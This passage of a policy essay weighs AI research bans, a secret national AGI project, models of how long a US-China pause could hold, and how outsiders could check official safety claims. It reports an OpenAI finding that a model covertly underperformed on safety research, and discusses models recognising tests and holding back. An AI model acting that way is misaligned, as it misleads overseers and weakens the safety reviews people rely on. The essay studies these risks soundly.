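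Two of these conditions depend on a healthy community of experts. A track record means little unless people outside the team that produced it can tell a real solution from one that only looks good. Consensus is worth more when the people who agree could have disagreed without losing their jobs. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 statement on superintelligence in which tens of thousands of people demanded "broad scientific consensus." Agreement among a few dozen government scientists would hardly meet that demand if a ban on teaching and publishing had driven most of the field away.

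The draft restricts capability research but leaves alignment research legal, which is the best reply to the concern about losing outside experts. In the plan's fifth stage, with the halt in place, the world would work on alignment and the other problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence. The technical body could authorize special training runs for safety evaluations, even above the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Researchers would also have many existing models to study. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A university group could spend ten years learning how these models work and publish its findings.

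This reply is fairly convincing for researchers who study how existing models work internally, but less so for those who want to train models differently. Any training run above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence of illegal research. Someone who invented a new way to train honest models would need the technical body's permission to test it at that scale. The United States and China could each veto a change to the list or an exemption. Further training of a model that predates the agreement would have to stay under 10²³ operations, which is enough for many experiments but not all.

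Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems. A decade of success with the models of 2026 would then be incomplete evidence about superintelligence, and researchers would have to argue from theory about the rest. Even if every official were generous, researchers would need critics who could find the gaps in those arguments, which is one more reason to keep the field large and open.

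The draft articles contain no test for ending the halt. The agreement lasts indefinitely, and its governing council can amend it by consensus. The drafters could improve this without weakening their case against capability research. They could name alignment and interpretability as protected fields, guarantee the right to teach and publish in them, and require the council to hear from researchers employed by neither government before it lifts the restrictions. People would still dispute where alignment work ends and capability work begins, but officials would at least need a reason to move the line.

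### The security argument for a closed national project

The other case for secrecy starts from the risk of theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2024, when, by his account, the company fired him. He later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no startup could handle superintelligence. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that he expected the leading companies to merge into it "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and the final stage of development to take place in a secure government facility.

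In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. The commission asked Congress to fund a program modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) described all the leading American labs as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and presented government involvement as the remedy.

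ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports the latest evidence about security, from a Financial Times story of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with security assessments said that OpenAI and Anthropic rated at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale. RAND, an American research organization, designed the scale to measure how well a developer protects its models' weights. Level three should stop conventional cyberattacks but not a capable state. Thieves who copied a model's weights would gain most of its abilities without paying to train it, and could run it without the developer's safeguards.

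Nobody has published the assessments, and Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify the story. But its main point does not depend on anonymous sources. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already admitted in August that neither its own security nor any other leading developer's was good enough against sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, also put them below level three.

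The case for restricting AI research matters more than it did a few years ago, because AI companies now know things that governments would like to keep quiet. On December 2 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. If a lab has found a way to break codes that protect banks and diplomats, even strong supporters of open research might want it to say little until people have replaced those codes.

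The security case is therefore strong, but it does not by itself justify a government monopoly. Rosen wants the companies to receive classified threat assessments and specialized help. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the government should require them to do more. Both could happen while the companies stayed private. On the same day as the Financial Times story, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called for independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, so he evidently did not think tighter security ruled this out.

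### What a closed project would require

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the defences such a project would need against a rival like China, which could assign a thousand or more specialists to the attack. The government would have to meet RAND's security level five by keeping the weights in guarded buildings with no outside network connection, checking the supply chain of every computer, and watching its own staff for signs of betrayal.

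The article also describes drawbacks. A background check can take months or years, and nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China by one count, so the project might be unable to clear many of the people it most needed. Others would refuse to live and work in isolation while private companies offered them good jobs. A publication ban would give them less reason to refuse, since those companies could no longer offer the same work. But a Chinese-born researcher who failed the check would then be unable to do frontier research anywhere in the United States, and might take a job in Beijing.

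Sella Nevo, who led the writing of RAND's security scale, told AI Frontiers that only small groups would have to work under level-five conditions, the strictest on the scale, because most work at a lab does not require direct access to the full weights. This supports Kokotajlo's view that a developer can secure the weights without silencing the experts.

But Nevo also says that nobody can reliably connect a model to the internet while ensuring that attackers cannot extract its weights through its answers. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model by sending it queries. Kokotajlo's ten thousand outside researchers would send many queries, so his plan carries more risk to the weights than it first appears. The usage limits that commenters suggested would reduce this risk, and so would bringing outsiders to the computers, as OpenAI did with Wijk and colleagues.

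*America's Superintelligence Project* concedes that a national project would not be easy to set up or secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that direct government control would not by itself make development safe, and proposes seven safety features for such a project. Gibbons (2026) goes further in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

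Aschenbrenner responds to worries about power by saying that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). Perhaps they would hold again, but Congress would need expert witnesses who were free to contradict the project, and a publication ban would leave few of them.

### Whether a single project would be more cautious

Supporters can also claim that a central project would make AI safer. If one project replaced several American companies, developers would no longer have to cut corners to beat domestic rivals, and the project's managers could use the country's lead to take more time on safety, though nothing would force them to. The US-China Commission wanted its project in order to race China, and Chinese leaders might well respond by speeding up their own.

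*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers one way to estimate how much time a lead leaves for caution. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the gap each month, so it helps less as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops completely in this model, the follower takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

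Gan uses risk figures as inputs rather than estimating them. They come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, in which full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The combined chance is 80 percent when both countries race, and it falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research.

Secrecy can give the leader more time to pause without losing its lead. If better security halved the rate of diffusion, the leader could pause for 15.2 months, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to 18 percent. This is the best quantitative support in this literature for keeping algorithms secret. It also suggests that protecting the weights alone is not enough, since ideas can spread without them.

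But Gan's calculation assumes that the leader learns about safety at the same rate however few people can see its work. Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would slow this learning. On Gan's figures, if secrecy slowed safety research by about a fifth, a secret program would learn no more in a 15.2-month pause than an open one would in 12 months (12 ÷ 15.2 = 0.79). Slower diffusion would still reduce the risk in other ways, because the follower would reach dangerous capabilities later. But a slowdown of a fifth is not large for a project that has shut out most of the world's alignment researchers.

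Gan also finds that if the leader caps its own monthly risk while the follower keeps racing, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable, which lets a less careful rival catch up. A national project trying to be careful would do better to slow down early or persuade its rival to slow down too.

### How long a joint pause could hold

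Gan mainly asks how long two rivals could keep an agreement to stop, with the AI Futures Project's Plan A in mind, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. He argues that the agreement becomes harder to keep over time even if both sides comply, because data centers keep growing during the pause and a country that cheats later can cheat faster. If computing power doubles every six months, as in his example, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had paused. It would need 8.6 months if it broke the agreement after one year, and 5.7 after two.

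He then works out whether each country would still choose to comply. In invented units, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival cheats. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets 1.0. If p is the chance of getting caught in time, a cheat gets 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average. That is less than 2.5 only when p is above about 32 percent.

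When the window is shorter, inspectors must work harder to reach 32 percent, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the amount it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, that is enough as long as the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

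Verified joint safety research extends this period to 25.5 months. Gan assumes both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and inspectors can confirm it. In his simulation of a three-year pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk he had assumed for two cooperating countries. The payoff from cooperation is then about 2.6, cheating becomes less tempting, and a window of 5.4 months is enough.

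| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified joint safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart after it detects cheating | 10.9 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing and gains nothing from diffusion | Never holds |
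| Governments face the scenario's own catastrophe risks | 10.4 (and only from month 6.1) |

Gan does not offer the figures in months as forecasts. He says the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and he fixes the time available to answer a cheating leader at 12 months. He also assumes that overtaking a frozen rival is decisive, that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that a country can restart immediately. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The estimated benefit of safety research also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent with it.

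The direction of the result is more credible than the dates. Safety research gives both countries more to lose if the agreement fails, which should help whatever the exact payoffs are. The extra months still fall far short of Plan A's five years. Slower growth in computing would do more, and Scher and colleagues' draft allows for it by letting its council limit the number of AI chips made each year.

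The condition that inspectors can verify the safety research matters a great deal for a research ban. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need expertise to tell whether a rival's alignment team was making progress or only filing reports. A ban that let this expertise disappear would remove one of the few terms that could make the pause last. Gan's monitoring costs also cover only the resources countries spend, not what a government might lose by letting foreigners into its secret sites. That loss would be greatest for a government that had already moved its AI work into a closed national project.

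## Would expertise outside the state survive?

Inspectors, expert witnesses and independent critics now learn their trade at companies and research groups. A research ban would close some of these and shrink the rest. Some expertise would last for years, because people would remember what they had learned. Whether it would be of any use against a secret program is harder to say, because that depends on how far the program had advanced.

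### How the outside experts would disappear

Suppose there are 10,000 outside experts when a ban begins, which is within the range of current estimates. If 15 percent of those remaining leave each year and nobody trains replacements, 10,000 × 0.85ᵗ are left after t years. Half are gone in a little over four years, about 4,400 remain after five, and about 2,000 remain after ten.

The 15 percent figure is made up, but people would have clear reasons to leave. A doctoral student commits about five years to a subject, usually with a job in mind, and under a ban AI companies could no longer use much of what the student had learned. Scher also expects investment to shrink. If the law also forbade teaching the restricted methods, even a willing professor could teach only part of the subject.

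The experts who stayed would have little to practise on. People who look for faults in frontier models improve by working on each new model, because new models fail in new ways. After a ban, they would have only the last public generation of models. They would learn its faults very well, but they wouldn't know which of those faults the state's current model shared.

Under a ban that exempted the state, some experts would also join the government program, the only employer with current models. Even those who resigned after a few years might never return as critics, because Americans who have had access to classified information must keep it secret for life.

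Others would leave or go quiet for fear of prosecution. Scher's list of ways to enforce a ban includes polygraph tests, which he notes have not been scientifically established as reliable for screening, and sting operations, in which officials would pretend to recruit for an illegal project. If a stranger asked about training methods, a researcher who couldn't tell whether they were a student or an inspector would have good reason not to answer. This would be hardest on people in fields such as interpretability, which would be legal but close to the forbidden ones, and many of the best critics would come from those fields.

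The table shows how the example changes if the state hires heavily in the first year or if universities keep training some new experts.

| Years after the ban | 15% leave each year | 30% leave in the first year, then 15% | 15% leave each year, 500 new experts trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,400 | 3,700 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,600 |
| 20 | 400 | 300 | 3,600 |

After ten years, the early hiring spree has reduced the number of experts outside the state by about 350, and the lack of students has reduced it by nearly 2,700. With 500 new people a year, the total never falls below about 3,300 (500 ÷ 0.15). Some training could continue in alignment and interpretability, which the draft treaty leaves legal, if universities still had the money and the students.

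People would keep their knowledge for years after a ban, even though research could collapse within weeks. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, depending on how credible the enforcement is. In the example with no training, the number of experts takes much longer to fall that far, reaching 10 percent after 14 years and 1 percent after 28. If a government lifted the ban after three years, about 6,100 of the original 10,000 experts would remain, out of practice but able to start again.

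After ten years of a state-exempt ban, the 2,000 remaining experts would know only models that were ten years out of date, whereas under a full halt that everyone obeyed they would still understand the strongest models in existence. Their outdated knowledge would probably matter more than the fall in their number. If each reviewer had a 2 percent chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, ignoring any blind spots they share, at least one of the 2,000 would almost certainly find it, so losing four-fifths of the original experts would make no practical difference. If outdated knowledge cut each person's chance to 0.02 percent, the same 2,000 would find the flaw only about a third of the time.

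### Skills that nobody wrote down

Experts who leave a field also take their tacit knowledge with them, the part of their skill they never wrote down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the bomb and the recollections of its designers. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense become "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work rather than simply copy it.

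The two sociologists summarized their evidence for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The physicist Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised him not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

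Countries that tried to copy the bomb also found it hard. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the design. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. Missing know-how explains only part of these delays, because producing the nuclear material also took a massive effort, especially in a country devastated by war.

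In the 1990s, designers at the two American weapons laboratories insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer programs, some of them a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgment. No more than a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described archivists at Los Alamos bringing back retired designers for videotaped interviews to try to record details that blueprints could not show. According to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that runs the laboratories, said some years later that the people still working there who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding would fit in one bus.

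US weapons designers had security clearances, government salaries and full access to the records, but their numbers fell because the country had stopped developing new weapons and younger staff had no chance to practise. A full halt on AI would probably have the same effect on government researchers, whereas a ban that exempted the state would let them keep practising while only researchers outside it lost their skills.

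MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that losing these skills could help make disarmament last. Supporters of a halt on AI could hope for something similar, but people who want independent critics need AI expertise to survive outside the state. The more frontier AI depends on tacit knowledge, the better a research ban would work, and the harder it would be to rebuild a community of critics afterwards. If papers and code contain nearly everything that matters, critics could quickly regain their expertise, but anyone who wanted to build a forbidden model could quickly learn how.

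AI probably depends less on tacit knowledge than bomb-making does. A researcher who has the code and data for a training run can repeat it on other chips and get a similar model, without learning a physical skill like handling dangerous metals. Judgment still matters a lot in large experiments, because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale. Someone who has watched fifty such ideas fail will have a better sense of which ones to distrust than someone who has only read about the successes.

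A good critic has similar instincts about safety tests, such as noticing when a result looks too clean, and a ban would make those instincts hard to pass on.

### Fogbank

People often cite the US government's trouble with Fogbank, a classified material, as an example of forgotten technology. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The government had last made the material in the 1980s and had since dismantled nearly all the facilities used to make it.

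*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problem cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

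According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article in a Los Alamos journal, staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records and got a purer product than the original. But an impurity in the old material had been essential, so they had to change the new process to keep it. The records had evidently not made clear that the impurity was needed.

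In a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having forgotten how to make the material. It said such difficulties were normal when restarting complex production, but conceded that the retirements had complicated the work. By then it was making Fogbank that it considered at least as good as the original.

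GAO also blamed poor management, which weakens the popular version of the story. The new plant opened about a year late, and the whole program was delayed by almost exactly as long. Managers had moved money away from a pilot plant where staff could have relearned the process. In 2000, they had also dropped the idea of a substitute because they were confident they could make Fogbank again, having made it before.

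Fogbank is therefore better evidence that lost skills are expensive to recover than that they are lost permanently. The NNSA recovered the skills needed to make it within about eight years, using a pilot plant, several national laboratories and tens of millions of dollars. After a ban that exempted the state, a university group trying to catch up on frontier AI would have much less money and no access to the secret current models it would need to practise on.

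### Three physicists with a library

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to produce a credible nuclear weapon design using only public sources and unclassified computer support. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily some unnamed further country could get the bomb. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. Their work ended in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years.

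The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government documents declassified, has published the surviving records. Managers kept the physicists apart from the rest of the laboratory and let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. A State Department notice later said that the physicists had "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design".

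The historian Alex Wellerstein is doubtful. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he points out that the laboratory's own reviewers disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and thought their confidence unwarranted. He found no evidence in the heavily censored report that the design would have worked, apart from one participant's recollection of a remark by James Frank, the Livermore scientist who edited the report.

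The 2025 release strengthens the case for success somewhat, since it includes Frank's introduction to a classified briefing, in which he called the experiment a success. But the government still withholds the technical grounds for this verdict, so nearly sixty years later outsiders must rely on the laboratory's account of what three people without access to its secrets were able to work out.

If the laboratory was right, a few talented newcomers can rebuild a good deal of lost expertise in three years, provided they have a rich public literature. Unlike the wartime physicists, the three physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of research published since 1945. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have succeeded, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also told audiences that transferring real understanding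 was much harder than handing over blueprints, so he apparently saw no conflict between his experiment and the importance of tacit knowledge.

The physicists also had a fixed target, and by 1967 they had at best reached roughly the point the government reached in 1945. They wrote that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, and the government had possessed hydrogen bombs for more than a decade. A similar group working after an AI ban that exempted the state could probably reconstruct how the last public models worked, since papers published before the ban would still exist, but it would have no literature on whatever the state had discovered since.

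Secrecy law would add another difficulty. The three physicists had to get security clearances before they began, because any weapon design they produced would be classified from the moment it existed. If a government applied that rule to AI, an outsider who worked out a serious weakness in the state's models might be forbidden to tell anyone.

### How cryptography grew up outside the state

Cryptography is the most encouraging precedent. In the early 1970s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, dominated the field, and little research was published openly. Within about ten years, an active public field had grown without permission from either agency.

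Its founding idea was public-key cryptography. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other safely. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, realized in 1970 that this might not be necessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford, published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which contained essentially Williamson's method. They knew nothing of the work at GCHQ. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had independently developed related ideas.

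Small numbers can illustrate the method. Two people openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The first chooses a secret number, 6, and announces the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The second chooses 15 and announces the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The first person then raises 19 to the power 6, and the second raises 8 to the power 15. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who heard 23, 5, 8 and 19 still has to work out one of the secret numbers. This is easy here, but impractical for ordinary computers when the number used in place of 23 is hundreds of digits long.

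Anyone could discover and check this with pencil and paper, without seeing a secret document. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks and named it RSA after their initials. GCHQ was four years ahead of the public on that method and two years ahead on the other.

Some American officials tried to slow the field down. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the main professional society of electrical engineers, warning that publishing cryptographic research might break arms export laws. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that autumn, because the students had more to lose from a court case.

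In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher cites as a precedent for checking AI research before publication. One application came from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other from a group of private inventors with a device for scrambling speech. After protests, the government withdrew both orders within months.

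Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked for talks with the universities. In 1981 a study group organized by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review, in which authors could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, opposed even voluntary review. Some researchers cooperated and others refused. That same year, cryptographers held the first annual Crypto conference in California.

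This history is good evidence that outsiders can build a field alongside a dominant secret agency, but much weaker evidence about what would happen under a ban. Diffie and Hellman could legally publish, teach and recruit students, and banks and computer companies wanted what they produced. If the 1978 orders had stood and the government had extended them to ordinary papers, Davida and others might well have switched to other subjects. The NSA also stayed ahead of the public in some areas for years, as the history of the DES cipher shows.

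The cryptographers had another advantage that AI researchers would lack. A proof about prime numbers is as valid at a university as inside the NSA, but a finding about a 2026 AI model may not be true of a model the state trained in 2031.

### What small computers allow

AI researchers could do some of their work without a giant data center. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100 chips, and Scher relies on this estimate. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining and used the original papers to estimate how much computing each had taken to develop. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text.

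About half of the 36 would also have remained possible if nobody had been able to use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Nine needed almost no operations, many of them because they were just faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware to test, and one used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

The transformer is the most striking case. All the experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight older chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep 16 H100s, which could repeat all of those experiments in about 42 minutes at the speed they assume. A training run of 10²² operations, the size at which the draft starts to require approval, would take about a week on the same chips.

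Outsiders would therefore have enough hardware for much serious research, but a research ban would forbid them from developing a new transformer. Barnett, who belongs to the same institute as Scher, made these estimates to show that limits on computing alone would not slow AI much. The estimates also show how much a small group could still do in fields that remained legal.

Barnett's figures have several limitations. He counts only the experiments that researchers reported, so the total compute they used, including on failures, was higher, though they could probably have managed with less. He leaves out innovations that companies kept secret and everything done after pretraining. The first paper on an idea often tests it only on small models, and other researchers later use far more compute testing it on large ones.

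The computing needed for innovations is also rising. The hardware used roughly doubled each year, and the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible number. If these trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s, more than 60 times what the draft would let a private group keep. But Barnett points out that the trend comes from years when leading labs had plenty of computing. Researchers with less would run smaller experiments, stop failures sooner and look for ideas that need less computing.

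People who evaluate AI models need less computing power for much of their work than people who develop them. A university group could train a hidden fault into a model whose weights are already public and ask students to find the fault. If the training stayed within the legal limits, the exercise would give newcomers practice and show their teachers which methods work. Students could also learn to design fair tests and distrust convenient results, skills that would stay useful much longer than knowledge of any particular model.

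Outside researchers would still not know whether their methods worked on the state's models. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important algorithmic innovations help by different amounts at small and large scale, and methods for finding faults may depend on scale too. A technique that exposes deception in a small model might fail on a larger one that is much better at deceiving people, and only someone with access to the larger model could find out.

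### AI systems in place of missing experts

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on tacit knowledge dying with the people who have it, and AI models are a partial exception. A model that can debug a training run or search another model for faults has skills that nobody wrote down, but its weights are a computer file that people can copy and keep for decades. If outsiders kept capable models, the 2,000 experts left after ten years might do as much work as the original 10,000, or far more.

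Scher writes that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, a hidden project would need computing power but no human experts. An outside group that wanted to check the government's claims would also need computing power but no human experts, as long as it could legally run a good enough model.

The designers of a ban would have good reason to stop outside critics from using AI to study other models, because a model that can find faults in other models could probably also help to improve them. Scher's options include screening all AI prompts and responses for signs of restricted research. Officials could also allow AI chips to run only approved models. He suggests that a treaty might limit code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research ability. He warns that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so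 cautious officials might approve only weak models, and outside critics would lose access to the models most useful to them.

If a state program were exempt from the restrictions on everyone else, outsiders would soon be using older AI systems to look for faults in newer ones, even if the law let them keep the best public models of 2026. More likely, they would be looking for faults in the government's description of the newer systems.

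It is also uncertain how far anyone can rely on an AI system for this kind of work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its frontier models did worse on some safety research than on comparable work to improve AI capabilities, without telling its users. People who relied on such a model to examine a safety case could get a poor review without realizing it.

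This matters less when the AI system reports a fault. If it reports that a certain request makes another model ignore its safeguards, a person with access to that model can send the request and see what happens. But if it reports that it found no faults, a human expert has to judge whether it searched properly, which takes much the same skill as doing the search. A community of 2,000 experts could divide up that checking. If only a few dozen remained, they could run just as many AI reviewers but would have time to check only a small part of the results.

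Outsiders could test an AI reviewer by hiding known faults in public models and counting how many it reported. If it found 18 out of 20, they might reasonably trust it to find most faults of the same kind. But the reviewer might recognize the test and work harder than usual, and people can only plant the kinds of fault they already know how to make.

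## Can outsiders check an official safety claim?

Even the best outside experts can do little to check an official claim that a model is safe if the claim is all they have. They need the model, the methods officials used to test it, and the results of those tests. A government can withhold any of these while releasing the rest, and what outsiders can find out depends on which it withholds.

### What a check requires

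Outsiders who can use the model can run their own tests, including ones the officials never thought of. Some tests only require sending it questions, but interpretability researchers usually need the weights. Outsiders who know the official test methods can judge whether those tests could have caught a particular fault, even without access to the model. Detailed results show them how close the model came to failing and how many attempts the testers made before reporting one.

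Suppose an agency decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it breaks into more than five of 20 practice computer systems. The agency runs the test and announces that the model passed. An outsider who hears only the announcement doesn't know that the limit was five, or whether the model broke into five systems or none. The testers may have given the model ten minutes for each system, when a patient attacker would give it a week. The model may also have recognized the test and held back, as Stix and colleagues feared a scheming system would.

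If a government agency published its methods and results but kept the model secret, outsiders could find many of the problems with its safety claim by reading. Scientists usually review each other's papers this way, without repeating the experiments. If the agency released the model but not its methods, outsiders could test the model from scratch, which takes more work but doesn't depend on the agency's honesty. If it released nothing, they could judge the claim only by the reputation of whoever announced it. A ban that exempts governments would allow a government to keep everything secret, and over time it would also leave fewer people able to understand the methods if they were ever released.

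Some secret programs leave traces, such as fallout from nuclear tests, that outsiders can measure with their own instruments. A model on a guarded government computer leaves no such traces unless it breaks out. Hugging Face learned about OpenAI's agents through such a breakout.

### What an unchecked assurance is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much an official safety claim should reassure anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 systems are unsafe and that officials approve 95 percent of the safe ones. They correctly approve 76 systems (80 × 0.95).

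If 20 of 100 systems are unsafe and official evaluators approve 76 of the 80 safe ones, the value of a favourable report depends on how many unsafe systems they also approve. If they approve 20 percent of the unsafe systems, 4 of the 80 approved systems are unsafe, so a favourable report lowers the risk from 20 percent to 5. If they approve 80 percent, 16 of the 92 approved systems are unsafe, and the risk is still about 17 percent, which is hardly better than having no report.

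Let u be the chance, before any testing, that a system is unsafe, m the share of unsafe systems that officials approve, and s the share of safe systems they approve. The chance that an approved system is unsafe is um / (um + (1 − u)s).

| Share of unsafe systems that officials pass | Risk after they declare a system safe | Risk after they declare it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 83% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |
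| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

An outsider who hasn't seen the methods doesn't know which row applies. Someone who thought the 20 percent and 80 percent rows equally likely should put the risk after a favourable report at about 12 percent. An official who knows that the tests are strict can honestly put it at 5 percent. Both are reasoning correctly from what they know, though the official may find the public unreasonable. Only publishing the methods or a trusted outside check can bring their estimates together.

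Officials with poor tests can still give a useful warning. Even in the 80 percent row, an unfavourable report raises the estimated risk from 20 percent to 50 percent, because these officials rarely fail a safe system. A secret program is therefore more believable when it announces bad news, though it may choose not to announce it.

A second examiner can make up for a weak first one. If officials who pass 80 percent of unsafe systems approve a model, and an outside examiner who passes only 20 percent of unsafe systems also approves it, the risk that the model is unsafe falls from 17 percent to about 4 percent. This assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, which they wouldn't if the outsider only read the officials' summary or ran the same tests.

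Outsiders can't tell from a press release how often a program approves unsafe systems. They could estimate this by planting known faults, if the program let them, or they could look at how earlier assurances from similar agencies turned out. American cryptography and intelligence agencies have made several assurances that outsiders were eventually able to test, though it often took decades.

### The short key and the secret tables of DES

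In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, wanted a cipher that banks and government offices could use for sensitive but unclassified data. IBM submitted a design, the NSA examined it, and in 1977 the government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The cipher was public, but IBM and the NSA would not explain some design choices. The NSA certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness.

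Outside critics objected that the secret key in DES was too short. It has 56 binary digits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), Diffie and Hellman imagined a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second. It would try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated it would cost about $20 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford.

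The bureau thought such a machine would cost more and arrive later, but anyone could follow the argument without seeing a secret document. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and used it to find a DES key in 56 hours. According to an internal history that the NSA has since declassified, the agency had wanted a key of only 48 bits and compromised with IBM on 56.

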